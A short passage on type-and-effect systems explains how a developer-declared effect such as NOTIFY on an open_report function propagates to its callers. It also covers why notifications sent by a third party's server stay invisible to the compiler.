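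Types can record that a read notifies someone, but only if a developer declares it. For example, a developer could define an effect called NOTIFY and attach it to open_report. The compiler would then add the effect to every function that calls open_report, so nobody could accidentally call one of them where the program allows only reads. If another company's server sends the notice, the developer first has to learn about it from that company's documentation or from a report's owner who asks why someone opened it.
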